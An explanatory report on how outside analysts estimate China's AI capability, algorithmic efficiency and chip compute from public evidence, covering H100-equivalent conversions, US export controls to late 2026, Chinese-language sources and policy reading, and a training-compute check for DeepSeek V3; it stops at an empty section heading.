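# Tracking China's AI progress and data-centre construction through public evidence

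## What analysts try to measure and the units they use

The United States and China develop most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence. Researchers outside China try to establish how good Chinese AI is, and how much computing capacity supports it, from public evidence such as Chinese-language articles, research papers, customs records and satellite images. They rely on this evidence because Chinese firms seldom publish how many chips they own, and foreign suppliers are hardly more open. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the newsletter ChinaTalk's count of the AI chips available to China, reports that all four major American cloud companies declined to say what share of their capacity serves firms based in China.

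The estimates matter most to people who write or criticise US export controls, the rules that since October 2022 have restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Whether those rules work depends on how many chips China still gets and how much its engineers can do with the chips they have.

### Capability, efficiency and compute

Arguments about "China's AI progress" often conflate three quantities. Capability is what Chinese models can do. Analysts measure it with test scores and often express it as a frontier lag, the time between the first US model and the first Chinese model to reach the same score. Efficiency is how much calculation Chinese methods need to reach a given level of performance. Compute is the capacity of the specialised chips used to train and run models.

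A country can gain on one of these measures while falling behind on another. A Chinese lab that matches an American lab's score may have found better methods or simply bought more chips.

Improvement in efficiency goes by the name of algorithmic progress: better methods let a model reach the same performance with less compute. Suppose that in 2025 a lab trains a model with 9 × 10^24 calculations and the model scores 70 on some test. In 2026 another lab scores 70 with 3 × 10^24. Methods have improved threefold in a year, as far as this test can show. In hardware terms, if the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, the first lab needed about 4,400 Nvidia H100s for 30 days and the second about 1,460. (The H100 is the American chip, released in 2022, against which analysts measure the others.)

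Analysts who use such a figure to compare countries need to account for the models' dates. If methods everywhere improve threefold a year, a Chinese lab that matches a year-old American model with a third of the compute has only kept pace. To show a Chinese advantage, an analyst would need an American model of the same date and score that took more compute to train. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can also save a lab a great deal of compute, but part of the computation then took place in someone else's data centre.

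Compute is also ambiguous, because it can mean what a country has or what one developer can put into one model. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) examines this difference for Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips. Huawei's production target for 2025 was 400,000 chips, which could in theory perform 10^28 calculations a year, over a thousand times the larger training run in the example above. But dozens of Chinese developers share the supply, a substantial part of it goes to running models, and large clusters of Huawei chips have historically worked well below their rated speed. Blablová and Rahman conclude that, despite the large total, the chips are probably not enough to produce leading models.

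### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. The usual remedy is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, defines by peak 8-bit speed:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10^15)

The divisor is the H100's speed. "8-bit" means the chip stores each number in eight binary digits; chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers. The speed has to be the "dense" one, which is half the figure Nvidia advertises because it excludes a shortcut for skipping zeros.

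Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, has a peak of 2.96 × 10^14 operations per second, compared with 1.979 × 10^15 for the H100, so one H20 is 0.15 H100 equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's estimate that China bought 1,495,352 H20s is therefore equivalent to 223,658 H100e. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a peak of 1.52 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 0.77 H100e.

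The Huawei conversions are less certain than the Nvidia ones. For the older Ascend 910B, ChinaTalk's totals imply 0.34 H100e per chip, while doubling the 16-bit speed that Blablová and Rahman list gives 0.38. This difference of about a tenth is separate from any uncertainty about the number of chips. Conversions can also go wrong by using a speed at the wrong precision. Epoch AI gives the speed of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, as 2 × 10^15 operations per second, but at 4 bits. Using that figure in the formula would make the chip equal to an H100, but its 8-bit speed is half as great, so the correct value is about 0.5. Official Chinese capacity figures, which are given in EFLOPS (billion billion calculations per second), carry the same risk of error when they omit the precision.

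A chip's usefulness depends on its peak speed, but also on its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read its own memory) and the speed of the link between chips. The table shows these two properties beside the H100e values derived from ChinaTalk's counts. The figures in the last two columns come from Blablová and Rahman for the H100 and the Ascend chips, and from published specifications for the H800 and H20.

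| Chip | H100e per chip | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link between chips (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.00 | 3.3 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 4.0 | 900 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 1.6 | 392 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 3.2 | 540 |

The unit is most misleading for the H20. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each token. An H100 can read through a hypothetical model with 40 billion one-byte parameters about 80 times a second, and an H20 can do so 100 times. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, two per parameter, so at 100 tokens a second the H20 uses less than 3% of its calculating speed. Its slow arithmetic hardly matters until the operator serves many people at once, when the chip can use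 a single reading of the parameters for all of them. In this simplified case, the H100 becomes faster at around 45 simultaneous requests. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, since the chip must read each user's stored context separately.

ChinaTalk calls the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for running models. That seems right for some workloads and wrong for others, but 0.15 H100e is too low for nearly all of them. H100e is a fairer guide for training, where the chip processes huge batches of text together and arithmetic is more often the limit. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a separate Inference Performance Index, which compares chips for running models by memory and inter-chip communication as well as speed.

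Software and reliability, by contrast, put Huawei at a disadvantage. According to Blablová and Rahman, developers complain that CANN, the software layer for Ascend chips, is poorly documented and crashes frequently. The only widely quoted performance figure comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese model developer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports it as the 910C performing 60% as well as an H100, whereas the formula implies 77%. It is unclear whether the 60% is relative to the H100's theoretical peak or its measured speed. Blablová and Rahman apply it to the theoretical peak, which would mean that the 910C reaches about 80% of its own peak. But real H100s reach only 70–75% of their peak in tests, so if DeepSeek compared measured speeds, the 910C reaches less than 60% of its own.

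A count of chips sold also includes chips that no longer work. ChinaTalk does not subtract burnt-out hardware, and notes that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips.

### Export controls, October 2022 to late 2026

China has such an odd mixture of chips because of US export controls. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that administers the controls, restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but almost the same arithmetic speed. In October 2023 the Bureau restricted those as well, and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a chronology for members of Congress, also lists country-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory from December 2024. These controls affect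 China's own chips, because AI chips need this stacked memory.

The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then approved them again in August in return for 15% of the proceeds. China's internet regulator raised security concerns about the H20 in July, and in September it effectively blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market.

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory (Congressional Research Service, *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal on 15 January 2026. Officials now consider applications for such chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The rule covers chips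 up to about 1.3 H100e, caps shipments of a product to China at half the volume sold for use in the United States, and requires an American laboratory to test samples first.

Since then Beijing has been the tighter constraint on imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, and that each firm had to keep most of its allowance of up to 100,000 chips outside the mainland. By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 counts as one H100e, so the Hong Kong stockpile would exceed the roughly 460,000 H100e that ChinaTalk estimates China had legally bought before.

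But the 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, put licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. Even at a low $10,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $6 billion. Either Nvidia booked much of the stock in other quarters or the figure is too high. Kress also said Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China, but gave no reason.

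The latest US rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, concerns remote access, meaning Chinese firms' use of chips in data centres outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as closing a way around limits on physical shipments. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre that they know will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100e, a small cluster by current standards. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue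 the service. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-owned buyers.

### The Chinese companies

The main model developers are the internet groups Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu and the younger specialists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax.

Huawei leads China's chip designers with its Ascend family, ahead of Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Cambricon and Hygon. SMIC, a contract manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's chips. ChangXin Memory Technologies leads the effort to produce high-bandwidth memory domestically.

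The state telecom carriers China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom operate large data centres, as do Huawei and the internet groups. Companies such as GDS and VNET build sites and lease them out.

Several firms have more than one role, which can lead to double counting. Alibaba, for example, designs chips, buys Nvidia's, rents out capacity and trains its own models.

### What each kind of evidence can inform

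Efficiency is the hardest of the three quantities to measure from outside, because an analyst needs both a score and a training compute figure for the same model. Developers often withhold the compute figure. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the documentation of the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's model-sharing platform as of May 2026. Among notable labs, only Zhipu AI had disclosed training on Ascend chips. Press reports have widely described DeepSeek as training on Ascend chips too, but its model documentation and technical reports do not confirm it.

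| Evidence | Capability | Efficiency | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-language writing, policy papers, interviews | Developers' opinions of their rivals | Which methods labs are pursuing | Plans, and complaints of shortage |
| Research papers | Scores the developer reports | Training compute, where disclosed | Occasional cluster sizes |
| Open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters) | Anyone can test them | Size and design, hence running cost | Very little |
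| Independent tests | Direct measurement | Only alongside a compute figure | Nothing |
| Company filings and sales figures | Nothing | Nothing | Chips sold, by type |
| Customs records and court cases | Nothing | Nothing | Imports, and diversion of chips sold to buyers elsewhere |
| Satellite images | Nothing | Nothing | Power and cooling at a site |
| Official statistics | Nothing | Nothing | National totals in EFLOPS |
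| Tenders and award notices | Nothing | Nothing | Who ordered which chips, and at what price |

Analysts have more kinds of evidence for compute than for anything else they measure, though nearly all of it is indirect. Chip designers mostly do not publish unit sales, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue that Nvidia and AMD report and divides it among their products. It is most confident in its Nvidia figures because it can check them against the total shipments Nvidia has disclosed for its two most recent chip generations.

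## Chinese-language writing, policy documents and interviews

Analysts read what Chinese officials, engineers and journalists write for each other, and talk to them when they can, to learn about intentions, constraints and debates. Nvidia's accounts can show how many chips it sold, but not whether a Chinese buyer's engineers kept the chips running or whether officials in Beijing would have preferred the buyer to choose Huawei. Chinese-language writing and interviews seldom provide chip counts, and the few they do provide often come from companies with a commercial interest in the figures.

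### Jeffrey Ding's translations

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has published the ChinAI newsletter since 2018. Most weeks he posts an English translation of a Chinese article or report, with his summary and comments. He describes the newsletter as a bet that Chinese people writing in Chinese know the most about many questions concerning Chinese AI.

Ding makes that bet partly because of what he calls a language asymmetry. In 2019 he observed that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments, such as a DeepMind breakthrough, within a day or two, while English-speaking readers had nothing comparable for China. He thought this left Western observers unaware of what was happening technically inside Chinese companies, so they consistently overestimated Chinese AI.

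Li Guofei, a respected figure among Chinese investors, interviewed Tencent insiders for a Chinese-language essay. They said that departments treated customer data as private property, so the company's algorithms had only vague information about its users. The department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms had no access to the WeChat team's data. Li also found that very few engineers worked solely on improving algorithms. Headlines at the time about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley on AI did not mention these problems.

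Ding chooses many of his articles by a reader vote. In *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, he explains that he scans his usual sources, previews ten recent articles that interest him and asks readers which to translate next. Votes from paying subscribers count slightly more. His lists mix technology news sites such as Leiphone and jiqizhixin with reports from CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and occasionally something more unusual, such as a long feature on an ice factory. This method is good at finding material that English-speaking readers did not know to look for. But the selection depends on one person's reading habits and his subscribers' curiosity, so the archive is not a representative sample of Chinese expert opinion.

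Ding does not endorse everything he publishes. In *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, he introduced an essay from *Beijing Cultural Review* by saying that some of its comparisons were too crude. He ran it because the journal is influential among Chinese liberal intellectuals and he wanted readers to know their views.

### Two cases from 2026

In early 2025, many articles described Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military adopting DeepSeek's models. Ding (2026) pointed out in *China's Compute Year in Review* that few people asked how they were doing it. A retrospective by Yilun Liu of Leiphone, which Ding translated, explained that they were using "all-in-one machines", which package hardware and a model together.

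Leiphone's reporters found that some of these machines ran only distilled versions of DeepSeek, and that owners struggled to update the software without changing the hardware. Most vendors wanted quick sales and many buyers wanted easy publicity. Companies that enquired seriously often gave up because they found they lacked the skills to maintain a system. After four months the machines were still in many catalogues, but hardly anyone was buying them. Adding up the announcements would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate of AI use or demand for chips.

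The same article describes a trick among companies that lease out compute. Several providers split a project, and one that does 20% of the work reports 100% of the revenue. If five companies shared a project worth 100 million yuan and each did this, they would report 500 million in total. Zhou Yu, a general manager at a financial leasing company, told Leiphone that many listed firms never meant to build a compute business and only wanted a higher share price. One manager's opinion does not establish how common the practice is, but it is a good reason to distrust capacity estimates based on compute-leasing companies' revenue.

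DeepSeek's V4 model, released on 24 April 2026, caused a more technical confusion. Gordon (2026) reported in the Fortune article *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that it came with "full support" from Huawei chips. That could mean that Huawei's chips can run the finished model, or that they were used to train it. Training on Huawei's chips would be much stronger evidence that China can do without Nvidia.

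Three days later Ding published an issue on V4. It linked to translations of two Chinese commentaries, *DeepSeek Overly Understated* and *Don't Overestimate Nvidia; Don't Underestimate DeepSeek*, and included a table of companies, release dates and improvements to attention, the part of a language model whose use of compute and memory grows with the length of the text. The table let readers compare DeepSeek's methods with other companies' work on the same problem, which gave them information about efficiency that a headline about price does not. About five weeks later he published an issue on how Huawei's CANN software could contribute to China's independence in compute. Chinese trade journalists had similar interests. Liao writes in *Inside DeepSeek's Industrial Turn* that they treated V4 as more than another benchmark result.

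By the middle of the year Ding was blunter about the hardware, writing in *Around the Horn (26th episode)* that outlets had spread misinformation by reporting that the latest DeepSeek and Zhipu AI models were trained entirely on Chinese chips. He gave no evidence in that short note. But ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* also concluded that DeepSeek's model probably still relied on Nvidia chips, and DeepSeek's own documents do not confirm the reports. Ding's claim is harder to assess for Zhipu, which has disclosed training on Ascend chips. He can still be right if Zhipu used them for other models, or for only part of the latest model's training.

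Ding contrasted the two companies with Meituan, best known for food delivery. Leiphone had reported that Meituan's LongCat-2.0 was the first trillion-parameter model trained fully on Chinese chips, in a cluster of 50,000. Translated material rarely gives a chip count, but this one is of limited use because Ding's summary does not identify the chip. The cluster would amount to about 17,000 H100e if it consisted of Huawei's 910B and 38,500 if it consisted of the 910C. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats Meituan's account as a claim to test, using technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates. That approach seems right, since translation brought the claim to foreign analysts' attention but cannot establish that the cluster exists.

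### Matt Sheehan's reading of policy

Matt Sheehan, a former journalist in China, works at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, where he studies how China makes AI policy. He follows phrases from one official document to the next, asks people who advise the government about the thinking behind those phrases, and watches what officials do afterwards.

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the "AI+" plan on 26 August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and public services. It set a target "penetration rate" for AI devices, agents and applications of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Sheehan warns in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that targets in such documents are often too vague to measure, and argues that they matter mainly as signals.

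He calls the process "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology is a priority. Local officials then take almost any action that might advance it, because they can expect better performance marks and faster promotion. Private companies and investors quickly follow the subsidies. After the 2017 national AI plan, for instance, a district police bureau in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people, and a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund. An analyst who accepts this account will spend less time on the plan's targets and more on local budgets and purchases.

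The 2017 plan came during what Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the "Go-Go Era", when officials invested heavily and regulated little. Sheehan doubted that local governments could afford the same response again. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and private investment in Chinese AI companies had fallen from roughly $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. He also described the opposite case, in which the richest cities still have money and can show that the technology is worthwhile before private firms spread it.

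Events have since weakened part of the pessimistic case. In March 2026 Moonshot AI was raising $1 billion, according to a Chinese report summarised in ETO's *OpenClaw takes China by storm* (2026). That round would equal more than a tenth of the total investment Sheehan counted for 2024. Zhipu AI and MiniMax had listed in Hong Kong in January. Funding evidently returned for the leading developers, though this does not help indebted county governments. Investment in AI companies is also a poor guide to compute, because it leaves out what Alibaba and ByteDance spend on their own data centres.

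The plan mostly restates existing policies on compute and contains little about the most advanced models. Some analysts, including Julian Gewirtz, have asked whether the emphasis on applications might hide a programme to build human-level AI. Sheehan does not rule this out, but he thinks the plan will be the Party's largest effort to direct scarce money, chips and talent, and so probably reflects its real priorities. That is a reasonable inference about where most of the resources will go, but a secret programme could matter a great deal even if it were much smaller than the AI+ campaign.

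*Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026) shows how a single phrase can be traced through Chinese policy documents. It adds 29 notes to the official translation of Xi's speech at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, his first in-person appearance there. One note concerns Xi's call to keep AI always under human control. Sheehan believes the phrase first appeared in a 2021 document on ethical norms. The document came from a Ministry of Science and Technology expert committee chaired by Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University. Two years later, the phrase appeared in Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative.

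In the 2010s, Chinese officials used the word "controllable" for the state's control over the technology and its supply chain. They began to write explicitly about humans losing control of AI only in the early 2020s, and they now use the word for both human control of AI and industrial control. A foreign reader who takes the word in an old document as evidence of an early fear of runaway AI has probably misread it.

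Many listeners wanted to know whether China would stop its companies from releasing open-weight models. Xi gave the subject one line, encouraging open source in much the same terms as in 2023. Sheehan took this as a restatement of existing policy, but he had expected a firmer endorsement from a fully committed leadership. He also noticed that Xi ended with a classical quotation about adapting to circumstances, though he admitted that he might be over-reading it. Laboratories told visitors to the same conference from the Asia Society, an American institute, that they felt no pressure to close their models, despite press reports to the contrary. The speech and the interviews are therefore consistent on the position in mid-2026, but neither is much use for predicting 2027.

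### The ranking exercise

Sheehan sometimes asks influential members of China's AI policy community to rank a list of risks by how concerned they are about each over the coming decade. They ranked AI's effect on jobs sixth out of seven in early 2024 and second in early 2026, when it was virtually tied with misinformation and far ahead of everything else.

In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan calls these surveys very unscientific. The participants are about a dozen people who inform government regulation and company policy. He acknowledges selection bias and says the rankings may not reflect anyone's deeply held beliefs.

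The small number of participants is probably the lesser problem. If 12 people ranked seven risks at random, the standard error of one risk's average rank would be 2 ÷ √12, or about 0.6 places. The standard error of the change between two such exercises would be about 0.8 places. Chance could easily swap two neighbouring risks, but it would be unlikely to move one from near the bottom to near the top. A different choice of participants could easily do that, and so could a change in which worries are acceptable to express in front of a foreign researcher.

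Official documents offer a partial check, because people outside Sheehan's circle wrote them. He found the following sequence.

| Date | Document or announcement | Content on jobs |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | State Council's "AI+" plan | Calls for stronger assessments of employment risk |
| September 2025 | AI Safety and Governance Framework 2.0 | Describes a significant decline in demand for traditional labour |
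| Late 2025 | National standard on AI's social impact | High-level, voluntary guidance on conducting the assessments |
| January 2026 | Announcement by the labour ministry | Promises documents on employment and AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | Calls for a comprehensive response to technology's effect on employment |

The shift is clearest in the governance framework, because the previous year's version discussed employment only in vague, benign terms. The documents are not fully independent of the ranking, since the participants advise the people who write such documents. Even so, the documents make it much less likely that the result was due to who happened to attend.

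Sheehan's account of why opinion changed rests on weaker evidence. Several influential people separately told him that a dispute in the city of Wuhan had made officials take job losses seriously. In June 2024 a taxi company there published a letter complaining about ride-hailing apps and Baidu's robotaxis, and the argument spread online after a robotaxi hit a pedestrian. One person also told him that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly ordering robotaxis and cancelling. Sheehan's 2025 article on the AI+ plan mentioned a "spate of protests" by drivers, but when he later searched for a record of the drivers' "strike", he found nothing. It may have been a rumour, or censors may have removed the evidence, though he thinks they are rarely so thorough. There is better evidence that the dispute influenced officials than that the strike happened, but his sources belong to a small policy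 community and may have heard the story from each other.

Interviews can leave basic questions about AI policy unanswered. Sheehan reports that in 2023 or 2024 China's leadership put the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, in charge of coordinating AI policy. He does not know whether the agency does this itself or through a committee led by one of its officials.

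### Translation services and laboratory visits

Several organisations do similar work on a larger scale. DigiChina, a project at Stanford University, translates and analyses Chinese laws and policy documents on technology. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translates a wider range of material, including an interview in which the scientist Mu-ming Poo described DeepSeek's R1 model as very fast progress "from 1 to 100" rather than an original breakthrough "from 0 to 1". In 2026 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) launched *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter that works from primary sources.

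Georgetown's ETO Scout covers more ground in less depth. It gives one-sentence English summaries of Chinese articles on technology, each with its outlet and date. ETO's *Big wins for Qwen and open-source* (2026) includes a January report that shortages of high-bandwidth memory had become a strategic bottleneck. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) includes a more surprising June report from Leiphone that large Chinese technology firms were increasingly buying Nvidia's export-controlled B300 chip directly instead of through intermediaries. If true, this matters a great deal for estimating imports, but the summary contains no quantities, so an analyst would have to find them elsewhere.

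Foreign visitors can ask about things that Chinese authors do not publish. *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026) describes meetings with founders, researchers and investors in Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou in the last week of April 2026. Many of the conversations were private, so readers have to take White's account on trust. White is chief technology officer of the PyTorch Foundation, which supports widely used AI software, and has spent years building relationships with Chinese developers. Those relationships explain White's access, but they might also discourage harsh judgements.

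Visitors' accounts are most convincing where several of them agree. The newsletter Interconnected (2026), reporting on a trip at about the same time, described researchers who believed AI should be safe but preferred building it to debating its risks in public. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) likewise found that leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance issue rather than a research priority of their own.

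People who met the Asia Society's visitors said that Chinese laboratories still want more high-end chips but have reorganised their work around the shortage. One burden is the time engineers spend adapting models to Chinese hardware, which a count of chips would not reveal. The same people also had requests for Washington, above all that it remove Chinese companies from its trade blacklists. This makes their descriptions of the shortage hard to interpret, because they could cite hardship as evidence that the controls are unfair or coping as evidence that they are futile.

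A remark carries more weight if it was recorded before the event it seems to explain. In February 2026, researchers told the newsletter AI Proem that DeepSeek was becoming a kind of infrastructure provider for other Chinese developers. After V4 appeared, AI Proem wrote in *DeepSeek's V4 makes Chinese AI labs look like one mega-lab* that the release fitted this description. It does, but the description is loose enough to fit many other releases.

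### Where this evidence goes wrong

Ding's bet failed in at least one important case, DeepSeek. When R1 wiped over $1 trillion from the value of technology shares in early 2025, Ding told Fortune (2025) that many people, himself included, had misjudged China's ability to make advanced breakthroughs. In 2019 he had warned against overestimating Chinese AI, but this time he had underestimated it. More reading might not have helped, because translators of Chinese specialists' work also miss what the specialists overlook. According to Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, China's own AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024.

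Analysts also draw on a small pool of outlets. Leiphone is the source for the reports on all-in-one machines, the Meituan cluster and the B300 purchases. Sheehan cited ChinAI when arguing that state-owned companies had adopted DeepSeek only superficially. A mistake by Leiphone could reach an English-speaking reader by three routes and look like three pieces of evidence. Outlets like Leiphone depend on access to the industry they cover, which gives them a motive to repeat company claims. But they also publish reports that embarrass the industry, and reports of failed products or inflated revenue generally deserve more trust than reports of a record-breaking cluster.

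Censorship distorts coverage of some subjects much more than others. The essay on Tencent and the exposé of compute leasing both appeared in China, so writers there can evidently criticise companies. They are far less free to write about collective protest or military programmes, so a lack of reports on those subjects is weak evidence that nothing is happening.

Translation can add errors, often in the words that show how certain a claim is. In *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, Ding gives an example from a professional translator. An English abstract mentioned "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly, meaning too little to support the conclusion. Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese that affirmed the evidence while noting some limits. Translation software has improved much since then, and Sheehan used Claude to translate the AI+ plan,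 checking parts of the result himself. But the English version of Liu and Qu's (2025) cover story on DeepSeek, in the business magazine Caixin, still carries a warning that AI translated it and may have made mistakes.

Better software will not resolve ambiguities in the Chinese or restore what official translations omit. The word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and official translators switch between them without much logic. The English version of the September 2025 governance framework omits the Chinese text's term "secondary risks", which Xi later used in Shanghai. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 "opportunities" in AI training and seminars. Sheehan infers from the Chinese noun that this means places for 5,000 people, not 5,000 seminars. Specialists also make mistakes. One of Sheehan's notes translates a standard slogan as "equal emphasis on safety and security",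 but the Chinese words beside it mean development and security.

Official announcements are a poor guide to when action will follow, and some never lead to anything. Two months after the labour ministry promised documents on AI and employment, Sheehan had seen nothing concrete. But documents that are neglected at first can still matter later. Regulators first required labels on AI-generated content in 2021 but hardly enforced the rule. They then revised it several times, and in autumn 2025 it became precise and practical.

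Analysts face the same difficulty when they use speeches to explain chip imports. On 29 April 2026 Ding Xuexiang, China's executive vice-premier, said that Chinese AI must follow a path of independent innovation. Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026), a consultancy analysis, used the speech to help explain why China was not importing Nvidia's H200 even though Tencent had signalled that it would buy. The explanation fits Beijing's later reluctance to let the chips onto the mainland, but nobody could have predicted from the speech when deliveries would start or how many chips would arrive.

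## Research papers and released models

Technical documents require less interpretation than speeches. Chinese developers publish a detailed report with many of their leading models, and often release the model too. Outsiders can then check some of the developers' claims and calculate some of the figures missing from the reports. Most of what analysts know about the efficiency of Chinese methods comes from these reports and models.

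### What a release contains

An open-weight release normally includes the model's parameters, code to run it, and a small configuration file that is enough to establish the model's design. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) uses the file for Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, to show that the model has 93 layers, of which 69 use a form of attention that needs less computation and 24 use a fuller form.

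Programmers can also rebuild a model's structure from its report. One such rebuild on GitHub, also called *Kimi K3*, has 2.778 trillion parameters, 104.1 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot's figures are 2.78 trillion and 104.2 billion. Parameter counts are therefore among the most reliable numbers analysts have, though counting conventions differ slightly. DeepSeek gives 671 billion parameters for its V3 model, while The Decoder, a technology news site, gives 685 billion for the same design. The larger figure includes an extra module released with the weights.

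A released model's parameters do not show how much text the developer trained it on, which chips the developer used, or how long the training took. Outsiders depend on what the developer chooses to publish about these facts.

Reports and launch announcements also contain incidental evidence. TechNode (2026) noted that DeepSeek's report on V4 listed nearly 300 authors and marked 10 of them as having left. Moonshot's launch announcement for K3 (Kimi, 2026) mentions tests on Nvidia's H200. It was published a month before ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received the first licensed deliveries of that chip. A few chips rented abroad would be enough for such tests, so the remark is only a lead.

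Research papers can indicate a model's design before its release. In March 2026, before DeepSeek released V4, the data-labelling company Kili Technology analysed three DeepSeek papers that observers widely expected to form the model's basis. V4 used two of the ideas but not the third, a lookup memory called Engram, which DeepSeek built into V4.1-Flash in September. The papers were a good guide to what DeepSeek was working on, but not to when it would use it.

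### How to estimate training compute

Most leading Chinese models are "mixtures of experts". The developer divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. K3, for instance, uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The amount of computation per token therefore depends on the number of active parameters, not the total number.

A simple rule gives the compute for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

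training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The rule became standard after Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used it in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). When a token passes through the network, in what is called the forward pass, each active parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass then calculates how the network's error depends on each layer's inputs and how it depends on each layer's parameters. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, which brings the total to about six operations per active parameter for each token.

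DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million H800 hours for pretraining, which allows a check. That is 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds, so each chip performed about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The H800's peak 8-bit speed is 1.979 × 10^15, the same as the H100's, so the chips ran at about 17% of that peak. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in 8 bits but kept some parts in 16 bits, where the peak is half as high. The chips' speed was 35% of the 16-bit peak.

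For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, whose 405 billion parameters are all active, on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which compares the two models, puts Llama's training at 30.84 million H100 hours. That also works out at 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second for each chip. DeepSeek's chip-hours are therefore ordinary for a model of V3's size. Only a total below about 460,000 would be physically impossible.

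The check would miss an understated token count, because DeepSeek probably calculated the total hours by multiplying a measured rate by the number of tokens. It says each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 180,000 × 14.8 is exactly 2,664,000. Understating the tokens would therefore have reduced the hours in proportion. The check also cannot show whether the chips were H800s, as DeepSeek says, or H100s.

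The rule itself gives a slightly low estimate. It omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text and probably adds 10–15% for V3. It also omits the extra module that V3 uses in training to predict more than one token ahead.

### Where the $5.6 million came from

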